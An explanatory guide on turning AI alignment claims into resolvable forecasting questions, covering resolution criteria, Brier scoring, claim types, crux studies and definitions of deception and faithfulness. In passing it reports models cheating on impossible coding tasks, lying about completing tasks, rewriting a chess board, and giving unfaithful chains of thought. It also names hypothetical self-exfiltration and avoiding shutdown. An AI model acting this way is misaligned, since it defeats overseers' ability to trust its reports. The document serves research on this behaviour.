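# How to turn AI alignment research claims into forecasting questions that can be resolved

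## What a resolvable forecasting question is, and why alignment claims resist becoming one

A forecasting question is a question about a future fact, with written rules for deciding the answer. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers, someone later applies the rules to determine which is correct, and a formula scores the probabilities against the outcome. Many of these questions concern politics and economics. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015), a political scientist whose team won a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence research agency IARPA, mentions Spanish bond yields and the Scottish independence referendum. Claims from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, are much harder to put in this form.

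Alignment researchers make several kinds of claims. Some come from interpretability, which is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Others concern training methods, often fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Still others are predictions about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend while appearing to comply. Researchers often look for signs of scheming in the chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem before answering.

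A researcher might give a probability of 0.8 to the claim "this training method removes deception", but nobody could score that forecast because there is no agreed outcome that would make the claim true or false. Two years later, one laboratory might report that a model trained with the method lies less often on a set of test prompts, while another finds that the same model still misleads users when its instructions suggest that nobody is monitoring it. The researcher could cite the first result and a critic the second, without either misreading the claim. "Removes" could mean a rate of zero, a rate too low for a given test to detect, or just a large fall, and researchers use "deception" in several senses. The claim also has no date and no named model, so a defender can respond to any bad result by waiting for a better version of the method.

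### The parts of a question

Operationalizing a claim means restating it as something people can observe and decide. A published measurement is a convenient place to start. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's capabilities and safety published at its release. On impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. The table shows an invented question based on that figure.

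| Part | Its function | In the invented question |
|---|---|---|
| Text | States the question in a sentence | Will the first Claude Opus model of 2027 try to cheat on fewer than 20% of impossible coding tasks? |
| Resolution criteria | Fix which outcomes count as yes, no or void | Yes if the default rate for that model is below 20%, no if it is 20% or higher |
| Resolution source | Supplies the evidence | The model's system card, in its first published version |
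| Resolver | Applies the criteria and declares the answer | A named researcher who does not work for Anthropic |
| Horizon | Runs from the opening of the question to its resolution | 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2028 |
| Void rule | Cancels the question without a score | Void if Anthropic releases no Opus model in 2027, or if the card has no rate for the same tasks |

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read the criteria carefully and reasonably interpret them differently, one will get a poor score through no fault of their own. Even ordinary words can cause this. *Mantic Monday* describes a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be "out of power", which the rules extended to cover being prevented from fulfilling his duties. Read literally, that might include an interruption of half an hour.

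A question's author also needs to decide whether to ask what a document will report or what is true, with the document as a good enough guide. Metaculus assumes the second unless the author stresses otherwise. In the invented question, the two could have different answers, because Anthropic might publish 18% and outside researchers might later find that the true rate was 25%. The words "in its first published version" make the question about the figure in the card.

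Void rules cover two kinds of failure. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because reports conflict. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them, or rested on an assumption that turned out false. Both failures are more likely over long horizons. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a media outlet on which the criteria depend, which may close and leave the question with no answer unless the criteria include a fallback.

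Platforms differ in who writes the question and who resolves it. On Metaculus, any user can propose a question, moderators select and edit the proposals, and only administrators resolve them. On Manifold, a prediction market with play money, any user can open a market, and the same user resolves it. Moderators step in for abandoned markets and blatant errors, but under Manifold's rules they leave a poor but defensible resolution alone. On Polymarket, traders buy tokens that pay $1 each if the chosen outcome occurs. The company decides which markets to list, and users can only suggest them, according to Polymarket's *Can I create my own market?*. Anyone may then propose the outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone may dispute it within two hours by posting the same amount. After a second dispute, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA vote on the answer.

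These arrangements affect how vague an author can leave a question. Manifold expressly permits subjective markets, so a user could open one on whether a training method removes deception, with no further criteria. The market would resolve, but traders would be forecasting the creator's opinion rather than whether the claim is true.

### Scoring the answer

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The aggregate of user forecasts on Metaculus scored 0.108 on the questions that resolved in 2021.

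The squaring has a purpose. Tetlock describes Brier scoring as a way to reward people for reporting their true probabilities, and a little algebra shows why it works. Let *q* be what the forecaster really believes and *p* what the forecaster reports. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term on the right depends on the reported probability, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A researcher who believes 0.8 and reports 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.16. Reporting 1 to sound decisive raises the expected loss to 0.20, and reporting a cautious 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

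A useful forecaster needs discrimination as well as calibration. Tetlock defines calibration as events given a 70% chance happening about 70% of the time, and discrimination as giving much higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone who only ever answers 60% or 40%, and whose events occur at those rates, is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%.

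A single resolved question is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts well. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 on every question, and one forecaster always says 0.7 while another always says 0.6. The better forecaster gains 0.01 per question on average, but the standard deviation of the gap on a single question is about nine times that. Around 340 independent questions are needed before the expected gap is twice its standard error. Alignment has far fewer good questions than that, and each voided question reduces the number further.

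### The clairvoyance test

A question writer can check the wording with a thought experiment that Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test. The writer imagines giving the question to someone who can see the future and considers whether that person could answer it definitively as written. For Tetlock, a question passes if it can be resolved within a set time and with absolute clarity, leaving little room for debate about who was right. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who suggest research questions, gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on this test. The clairvoyant would first need to know what counts as a goal in an AI system and how to tell whether its creators supplied it.

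The deception claim fails in the same way. A clairvoyant with every transcript the model will ever produce would still have to ask which statements count as deceptive, whether those include lies the user requested, and how many are too many. But a clairvoyant could answer the invented question about Claude Opus by finding the number in the system card and comparing it with 20%.

A question can pass the test and still be impossible to resolve in practice, because a clairvoyant can see evidence that no resolver can. Consider the question "Will a copy of an unreleased model run on an outside server before 2028 without its developer ever finding out?" A clairvoyant could answer it once "unreleased" and "outside server" were defined. A human resolver could almost never resolve it as yes, since the evidence would have to stay hidden from the developer, who is best placed to find it. Many claims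 about scheming have the same problem because they involve concealment. A question writer therefore also has to ask who will be able to see the evidence.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and proxies

Better drafting would fix many vague claims in any field, but Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect a harder problem in alignment. They use alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which lie at two ends of a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on what is correct. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

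A question can be fuzzy and still resolvable. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people judge it easily, so a panel could settle a question that depended on it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a narrower class, which they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. A panel is little help with these tasks because its members may all agree and still be wrong.

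Their argument that alignment is full of such tasks starts from a comparison with capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. Capabilities researchers train a model, measure it on a benchmark, change the training and measure again, and the benchmark is usually close to what they want. The corresponding signal in alignment would be whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action. Researchers cannot safely collect that signal from a sufficiently advanced system, because they would have to put the system where it could do serious harm. Instead they use proxies, measurable outcomes that stand in for the one they care about, such as honesty evaluations, testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, probes of a model's internal activity, and trials of a technique on weaker and safer models. Someone must then judge how far a good result on a proxy carries over to deployment, and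 that judgement is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.

The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it is aimed mainly at the plan to hand alignment research over to AI agents. The step about proxies applies equally to human researchers, so it does not depend on that plan. It is strongest for systems more capable than people. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in present models is often easy to catch, because the models take obviously deceptive actions or state their intentions in the chain of thought. Alongside the Claude figure they cite one from OpenAI, that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples, and numbers like these are specific enough to forecast.

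Careful criteria can make the question about the proxy precise, but they don't make the inference from the proxy to the claim any clearer. If the first Claude Opus model of 2027 cheats on 10% of impossible coding tasks, the invented question resolves yes without dispute. A method that removes deception would produce that result, but so would training that happened to include similar coding tasks, or a model that had become better at recognising a test.

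### What a good question buys

Tetlock describes the general difficulty as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve cleanly tend to be narrower than the ones people want answered. According to *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve rigorously, and the answers could come too late to use. A good narrow question offers a partial check within a year or two.

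A forecasting question tests a claim better when the claim's truth makes a bigger difference to the probability of the event. Suppose Anthropic announces that it will use a training method on its next Opus model, and a reader thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the method removes deception. The reader thinks a cheating rate below 20% has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a yes raises the reader's probability for the claim from 0.3 to about 0.46, and a no lowers it to about 0.13. Both answers are useful, though neither settles the claim. If the reader had thought the low rate equally likely either way, the answer would have changed nothing, however carefully the criteria were written.

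In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find questions with this property. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who are highly skilled generalist forecasters, and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views on the risk from AI. They then estimated how much information each question would provide about a far-off outcome, human extinction caused by AI. These ratings depend on the participants' own estimates of how they would update, which nobody can yet compare with the outcome.

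Tetlock proposes making up for the weakness of single questions by asking them in clusters, so that each answer provides a little evidence about the larger debate. When he presented the idea, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that a country might take several aggressive steps, each for a separate local reason, without having become more aggressive. Tetlock agreed that the answers would not prove the country had become more aggressive, and claimed only that they would change the probability that it had.

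In alignment, the answers may also share a hidden flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but the real risk is much higher if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong. Ten forecasting questions built on those papers would have the same weakness, so ten favourable answers might provide little more evidence than one.

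## Choosing a claim and splitting it into questions worth asking

A question can have flawless resolution criteria and still be about something no alignment researcher needs to know. Wentworth (2022), an alignment researcher, made this complaint about the markets of the time in *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work*. He had searched Manifold for forecasts that might guide his work, and found many questions on capability timelines (when AI systems will be able to do various things) and a few on how society will react. Other platforms were much the same.

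Wentworth did not object to asking about one subject in many different ways, but he thought timelines seldom affect a researcher's daily decisions. He advised question writers to imagine a researcher or grantmaker at work, examining a network's weights, reading papers or reviewing proposals, and to consider which predictions would be most useful for that work. A question passes this test if its answer would change what the researcher does next.

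For his own work, for example, he wanted to know which recent interpretability papers would look correct and valuable a year or two later. He wondered whether infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses is exactly right, would be useful for real systems. He also asked whether anyone would prove a particular conjecture, and whether someone else would prove it if he didn't work on it. If he were confident that someone else would, he could work on something else.

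An employee of Manifold replied that markets could at least spread awareness of how fast AI was advancing. Wentworth doubted this, because most people neither trust prediction markets nor pay attention to them. When a commenter pointed to two other markets, he called the one on progress in interpretability mildly relevant, because he might leave interpretability to others if he expected the advance to happen without him. The other was about funding for alignment, and he already had a good sense of how much money was available. Another commenter thought that bettors prefer questions they can understand, forecasters want precise ones, and researchers want ones about their daily work.

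Later evidence partly supports the complaint. For their study of conditional trees, McCaslin and colleagues collected 265 AI questions from forecasting platforms around mid-2023, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold. They sorted the questions by topic, allowing more than one topic per question, and found that 191 concerned AI capabilities or investment and 47 concerned alignment. They left out questions resolving before 2027 and Manifold markets with fewer than 50 traders, which may have excluded the small, short-term markets that Wentworth wanted. One member of the team also compared the platforms' questions with 31 alignment topics that experts had raised in interviews, and judged that existing questions wholly or mostly covered only two.

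In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues posted a series of ten questions to Metaculus, based on their study. The counts are from before then and don't show whether the complaint still holds in 2026.

### Types of claim

How easily a claim can be turned into a question depends largely on the type of claim. The claims and questions in this table are invented, and each question would still need full resolution criteria.

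| Type | Example of a claim | A question it could become |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching | Will a frontier developer report such a model before 2028? |
| Prevalence | Models often cheat on coding tasks they cannot solve | What cheating rate will the developer's next system card give? |
| Comparison | Training by debate, in which models argue before a human judge, produces more truthful models than training on human ratings | Will the debate-trained version of a named model score higher on a named test of truthfulness? |
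| Mechanism | The model cheats because it has learned to value passing tests | Will suppressing a named internal feature halve its cheating rate? |
| Generalization | A lie detector built for one model works on others | Will the detector catch at least 80% of the lies in a test set from a named newer model? |
| Usefulness | Interpretability will help developers stop dangerous releases | Will a developer publicly give interpretability evidence as a reason for delaying a model? |

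Prevalence and comparison claims are the easiest to turn into forecasting questions because they are already about quantities. The writer has to specify the test, the model and the threshold, but the question stays close to the claim. Existence claims are easy to confirm, since one well-documented case is enough for a yes, but a no at the deadline may mean only that nobody found or reported a case.

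A generalization claim usually covers every model of some kind, including models nobody has built yet, but a question can name only a few. If the lie detector fails on the newer model, the general claim is false as stated. If it works, that is some evidence for the claim, and how much depends on how different the newer model is from the earlier one.

Mechanism claims are harder, because different causes can produce the same result. Suppressing the feature in the table might halve the cheating rate because the feature represents a wish to pass tests, or because suppressing it makes the model worse at writing any code, including code that cheats. A second question, on whether the model's performance on ordinary coding tasks also drops, would help distinguish these explanations.

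Usefulness claims are the hardest to convert because they compare what happened with what would have happened without the research, which nobody can observe. A developer might mention interpretability when delaying a release that ordinary testing would have delayed anyway. Instead of measuring usefulness directly, question writers often ask whether a particular researcher will judge the work valuable in a few years. Most of Wentworth's examples are usefulness claims, so the questions that would best guide research are often about the claims that are hardest to convert. The conjecture is an exception because its question can be resolved by checking whether a proof has appeared.

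Many claims combine several types. For example, *AI safety forecasting questions* (Mathers, Leech and colleagues, 2023), a list that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned, includes a question about whether any leading laboratory will report a model that "behaves worse" both when and because it thinks it isn't being observed. "When" makes this an existence claim, which experimenters can examine by running the same tasks with and without signs of monitoring. "Because it thinks" adds a claim about mechanism, and a resolver would need evidence about what the model represents. A laboratory could easily report the difference in behaviour without addressing its cause, and forecasters would then disagree about whether the question should resolve as yes.

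A writer can avoid that argument by asking a separate question about each part of the claim. The first could be whether the rate of bad behaviour rises by a stated amount when experimenters remove the signs of monitoring. The second could be whether the gap between the two rates disappears when they suppress the model's internal representation of being watched. This question would be void if the rate did not rise. The third could be the first question applied to the developer's next model.

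### What an answer is worth

Splitting a claim can produce dozens of questions, and most of them will not be worth a forecaster's time. A rough calculation helps with the choice. Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that a training method makes models honest about their own mistakes. A writer proposes to ask whether outside testers will find that the trained model admits at least 90% of the errors they plant in its work. The reader thinks a yes is 80% likely if the claim is true and 40% likely if it is false. The overall chance of a yes is

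0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

By Bayes' rule, the reader's belief in the claim after each answer is

P(claim | yes) = (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

P(claim | no) = (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.25.

A no changes the reader's belief more than a yes does, but it is also less likely. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the two resulting beliefs average 0.5, the same as the reader's starting belief. This holds for any question, because a reader who expected the answer to raise their belief on average should have raised it already.

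A less useful question is whether the developer will report that the method improved honesty on a test the developer chose. The developer would probably find a favourable test whether or not the claim is true, so the reader might put the chance of a yes at 80% if the claim is true and 75% if it is false. This question is easier to resolve than the first, since the answer will be in the developer's announcement, but it would change the reader's belief very little. A yes raises that belief from 0.50 to 0.52, and a no lowers it to 0.44.

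Dramatic events have a different weakness, since they are unlikely even if the claim is true. For example, the reader might give the model a 5% chance of volunteering evidence of a serious, previously unnoticed flaw if the claim is true, and a 0.1% chance if it is false. A yes would be very strong evidence for the claim, but the reader will almost certainly get a no and learn little from it.

McCaslin and colleagues use a measure that allows for this, the percentage of maximum value of information. It can be read as the share of the uncertainty about a larger matter that a question's answer would remove on average. A question that settled the matter completely would score 100%. The last column of the table gives the scores for the three examples, with entropy as the measure of uncertainty, as is standard in information theory.

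| Question | Yes if claim true | Yes if claim false | Belief after yes | Belief after no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers plant errors | 80% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| Developer reports improvement | 80% | 75% | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.3% |
| Model volunteers a hidden flaw | 5% | 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.49 | 2.2% |

The likelihoods are the reader's judgements, and someone else may reasonably choose different ones. Writing them down before the question opens makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome answer afterwards as irrelevant. Anyone who wants to use a market's price to estimate how likely the claim is to be true will also need them.

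A question can score high and still fail Wentworth's test. A researcher might abandon the training method only if their belief in it fell below 0.2, in which case neither answer to the question about planted errors would change their plans. If their threshold were 0.3, they would abandon the method after a no. The question writer therefore needs to know what decision the researcher faces as well as what they believe.

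### Splitting a disagreement

When two groups disagree about a large claim, it is natural to look for smaller questions on which they expect different answers or would react differently to the same answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, tried this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

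The Institute recruited 22 people with opposed views on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, and the Institute found them through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which the Institute defined as short-term indicators, usually resolving by 2030, that would produce the largest expected change in each group's view of the risk.

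The groups barely converged. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. The Institute expected even one of the best cruxes to narrow the gap only slightly when it resolves in 2030, by about 1.2 percentage points (roughly 5%) for the median pair of opponents, whose forecasts were 22.7 points apart.

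One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like replicate itself and avoid shutdown. This question was useful to both groups because the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration, and the concerned group would take some comfort from years of progress without one. Otherwise, the concerned participants' best cruxes tended to involve alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to involve lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI systems. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for both groups, which fits Wentworth's complaint about timelines.

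The 2030 questions may have had a small effect more because of the disagreement itself than because of how they were written. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Little that happens by 2030 could decide between those dates. The Institute also points out that a single question is unlikely to reduce a large disagreement by much, because if one could, the two sides would already disagree less. It did not ask how participants would react to several answers together, so the combined effect of the cruxes is unknown.

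McCaslin and colleagues, also at the Institute, started with individual experts instead of opposing groups. They used conditional trees, which are diagrams of possible events where each event raises or lowers the probability of later events and of a final outcome. Here the outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100. In interviews of about an hour, participants estimated its probability and then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would substantially change their estimate. They usually traced one path through three successive dates.

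A separate team wrote the resolution criteria, so the experts did not have to. The team drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases where the wording would give a false yes or a false no. It also adjusted thresholds that made one answer nearly certain, since forecasters can learn little on average from such a question. This division of labour suits alignment, where the people who know which events matter often have little practice in writing questions.

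Eight sceptical superforecasters then rated a selection of the questions, and seven of them also rated popular questions from the platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The highest-scoring interview question asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of voting, banking or other basic activities. It averaged 3.55% of the maximum score, but that average depended heavily on one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction a hundredfold if it happened. A question on whether a costly incident would lead developers or experts to conclude that a top laboratory's AI had behaved deceptively scored 0.98%.

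Eleven concerned experts rated the questions differently from the superforecasters, though only four to six of them saw any given question. They scored a question on whether the world would still lack an aligned general AI in 2070 at 14.7%, while the superforecasters scored it at 0.4%. A popular platform question about human-machine parity by 2040, the kind of timeline question Wentworth complained of, did fairly well with the experts, at 4.2%. The experts also rated questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 as far more informative than those resolving by 2030, with averages of 5.9% and 0.6%. An author who wants an answer within a few years may have to accept a much less informative question.

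People who disagree can also use each other's breakdown of a problem and fill in their own probabilities, an approach described in *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. This is easier than building a model from scratch, and it shows where their estimates differ.

The method takes a great deal of work, because the interviews and question writing all come before anyone makes the detailed forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could reduce this work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) have since built a system that generated 1,499 varied questions and resolved them several months later, using AI agents that search the web. They built it to test AI forecasters, which requires diverse and difficult questions. Finding questions whose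 answers would be evidence about an alignment claim takes a further selection step, and the likelihood calculation above is one way to do it.

### Important questions that nobody can settle

Some questions are important but hard or impossible to resolve. The list by Mathers and colleagues, which Nuño Sempere completed, gives an idea of how common they are. It rates hundreds of AI questions for importance from one star to three. Most of the three-star questions also have a label showing how someone might pursue them, such as through a forecasting tournament or a research project. One label is for questions that might be impossible or too difficult to resolve.

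Of the 146 three-star questions, 52 (36%) have that label. The proportion varies greatly by subject. It is 10 of 54 in the section on regulation and corporate governance, since laws and published policies leave a public record, and 11 of 20 in the section on safety and alignment. The alignment count may be too low, because six of the other nine questions there depend on the judgement of a panel, which Mathers and colleagues call a resolution council, or of another source still to be named. They describe the line between resolvable and unresolvable questions as fairly arbitrary, and note that Metaculus would accept fewer of their questions than Manifold.

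Some questions are hard to resolve because laboratories may not publish their precautions. Mathers and colleagues doubt, for example, that anyone could find out what proportion of leading laboratories monitor their large models for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only to protect other goals. Other questions depend on a comparison with events that never happen, such as how much more a year's work by a top safety researcher reduces the risk of an AI takeover than a year's work by an average one. They recommend rough estimates for that question and consider it a poor fit for a forecasting tournament.

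A small change of wording can sometimes make a question resolvable even when some of the relevant facts may be kept secret. The list asks how many AI laboratories will, by January 2026, have let the Alignment Research Center's evaluation project, which later became METR, examine a model before its commercial release. The list describes this question as unresolvable, then repeats it with the condition that the examinations be publicly known and describes the new version as suitable for a tournament. However, the new version leaves out any laboratory that allowed an examination and kept it secret. If laboratories became more secretive while allowing more examinations, the public count could fall as the true number rose.

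## Fixing the meaning of deception, faithfulness and monosemanticity

Researchers use the words deception, faithfulness and monosemanticity in several senses, and choosing a different sense can reverse the answer to a forecasting question. Faithfulness is how well a stated explanation, such as a chain of thought, reflects what produced a model's answer. A neuron or other unit inside a model is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. Deception has no short definition that most researchers would accept.

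### Deception

The broadest definition of deception is any false output. Few researchers would defend it, but it is easy to use by accident. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) complain in *Lessons from a Chimp* that reports of deceptive models often imply malice when the models may just have got their facts wrong. A narrower definition also requires the falsehood to benefit the model, for example by earning it a higher reward in training. Park and colleagues used a similar definition in a 2023 survey, based on the false beliefs a system produces and the outcome those beliefs serve.

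Other researchers compare the output with what the model believes. Kretschmar and colleagues, who study lie detection, define lying as a model stating something it believes to be false. One part of MASK, a published honesty test, gives the model a fact in its instructions and counts an answer that contradicts that fact as dishonest.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the strictest definition. It defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. The researchers focus on this kind of deception because a model that understood its situation could use it to pass safety tests, whereas developers can measure a habit like flattery and train it away.

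The table applies the four definitions to cases from these two papers. Some of the verdicts are open to argument.

| Case | False output | False output that benefits the model | Contradicts the model's belief | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives an outdated answer about an event after its training data ended | Yes | No | No | No |
| A model trained to answer wrongly when the user's name is Alice does so | Yes | No | Unclear | Probably not |
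| Gemini's instructions say that it is Qwen, another model, and it tells the user so | Yes | No | Only if the instructions left its belief unchanged | No |
| A model playing a guard hides a security breach from the president | Yes, within the story | Yes, within the story | Yes, by MASK's rule | Disputed |
| A car maker's AI assistant leaves an unethical request out of its report to an audit | No | No | No | Disputed |

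The guard prompt comes from MASK. When Smith and colleagues gave it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model wrote stage directions about its rigid posture and steady gaze before assuring the president that all was well. They doubt that it was trying to mislead anyone, just as an actor who says false things on stage is not deceiving the audience. They also asked four Google models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use. All except Gemma rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real users. This evidence is provisional, because asking a model whether a scenario is realistic may lead it to identify the scenario as unrealistic when it otherwise would not have.

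Instructions can also change what a model believes. When told "You can stop roleplaying now", Gemini almost always dropped the characters MASK had assigned to it, but Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of being Qwen. They think the instructions probably changed its belief about its own identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

Another of their cases shows the difference between lying and deceiving. They asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, told it that the correct answer would help them build a bioweapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan. Gemma knowingly gave a false answer, but it was hardly trying to make the user believe that answer.

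Testing a deception detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field does not yet have them. To label an answer as strategic deception, someone has to judge what the model believes and what it wants. An observer can usually assume an animal's goal, such as food, and infer its belief from its action, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and in a plain conversation its words are its only actions. The answer to a forecasting question about whether a detector will catch 95% of deceptive answers would therefore depend on who labelled the test set as well as on the detector.

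Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. If a model states in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive, that statement is a good label, but relying on such statements means labelling any unstated deception as honest. Researchers can fine-tune a model to hold a particular false belief, but checking that it does requires the same kind of evidence as before. Testing for known falsehoods avoids questions about intent, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

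Another of their suggestions, varying the circumstances, is more useful to question writers. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit rather than an attempt to influence what the owner believes. Experimenters can likewise change what a model's target appears to know and see whether the model's false statements change. Resolution criteria can require such a change before an answer counts as strategic deception.

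Summerfield and colleagues criticise the evidence for scheming more generally, comparing it with research from the 1960s and 1970s that tried to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and the researchers recorded impressive moments like this without asking how often they would occur by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

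Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and language that attributes human intentions to models. For example, in a study of models playing chess against a strong program, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which they accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, and such a move could just be a bad one. In the car maker's case, the original study reported spontaneous deception, but the model had said nothing false and may not have considered the request unethical.

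Summerfield and colleagues propose supplying missing controls by keeping a test's structure but changing its story. Many studies give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and allowing a shutdown, and report that it sometimes chooses the alarming one. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better might waver just as often, and nobody would call that a threat. They argue that the methods so far are too weak to support strong claims either way, not that models cannot scheme. A question writer can apply this by asking how much more often a model misleads people in the test condition than in a harmless control.

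### Faithfulness

In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones. A plausible explanation convinces people, and a faithful one reflects how the model actually reached its answer. If a model copies an answer from a hint and then justifies it with sound chemistry, the explanation is unfaithful, but a chemist may still find it convincing. A panel that judged explanations by how reasonable they looked would measure plausibility.

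Hint tests, such as the one in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), try to measure faithfulness. Experimenters ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the experimenters check whether the chain of thought gives the hint as a reason. Summerfield and colleagues put the share of chains of thought that do at 20–30%, and a later paper quotes 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Summerfield and colleagues also object that nobody knows what rate to expect from a model with nothing to hide.

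The later paper tests how far such figures depend on the judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took data from a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), in which 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) answered 498 questions with five types of hint. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to match the hint. Young had three automated judges decide whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint:

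| Judge | How it works | Rated faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | Looks for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Phrase search and panel | Sends cases without a match to three language models, which decide by majority vote | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Decides whether the chain of thought presents the hint as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

Young traces much of the disagreement to two definitions of faithfulness: mention, which requires only that the hint appear in the text, and dependence, which requires the text to acknowledge that the answer relied on the hint. A model might write that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The phrase search classifies this as faithful because the hint appears. Claude Sonnet 4 classifies it as unfaithful because the text presents the answer as independent work. Young considers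 both readings defensible, but dependence seems closer to what most people mean by faithfulness. The model had answered differently without the hint, so its claim of independent analysis was probably untrue.

The gap was largest for hints that appealed to a user's or expert's opinion. The phrase search and panel rated 97.3% of those cases faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated only 53.9% faithful. They disagreed on 885 of these cases, and Claude was the stricter judge in 883. For hints that revealed how a grading program worked, the two rates were within 3 percentage points. The judges still disagreed about nearly a fifth of those cases, but the disagreements mostly cancelled out.

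Young had no human labels to compare with the judges' labels, so the experiment cannot show which judge was most accurate. All three judged only the visible text, so none could check whether the model's internal processing relied on the hint. Other researchers define faithfulness without requiring the model to acknowledge the hint. Lanham and colleagues altered the steps of a chain of thought to see whether the answer changed, and Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

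### Monosemanticity

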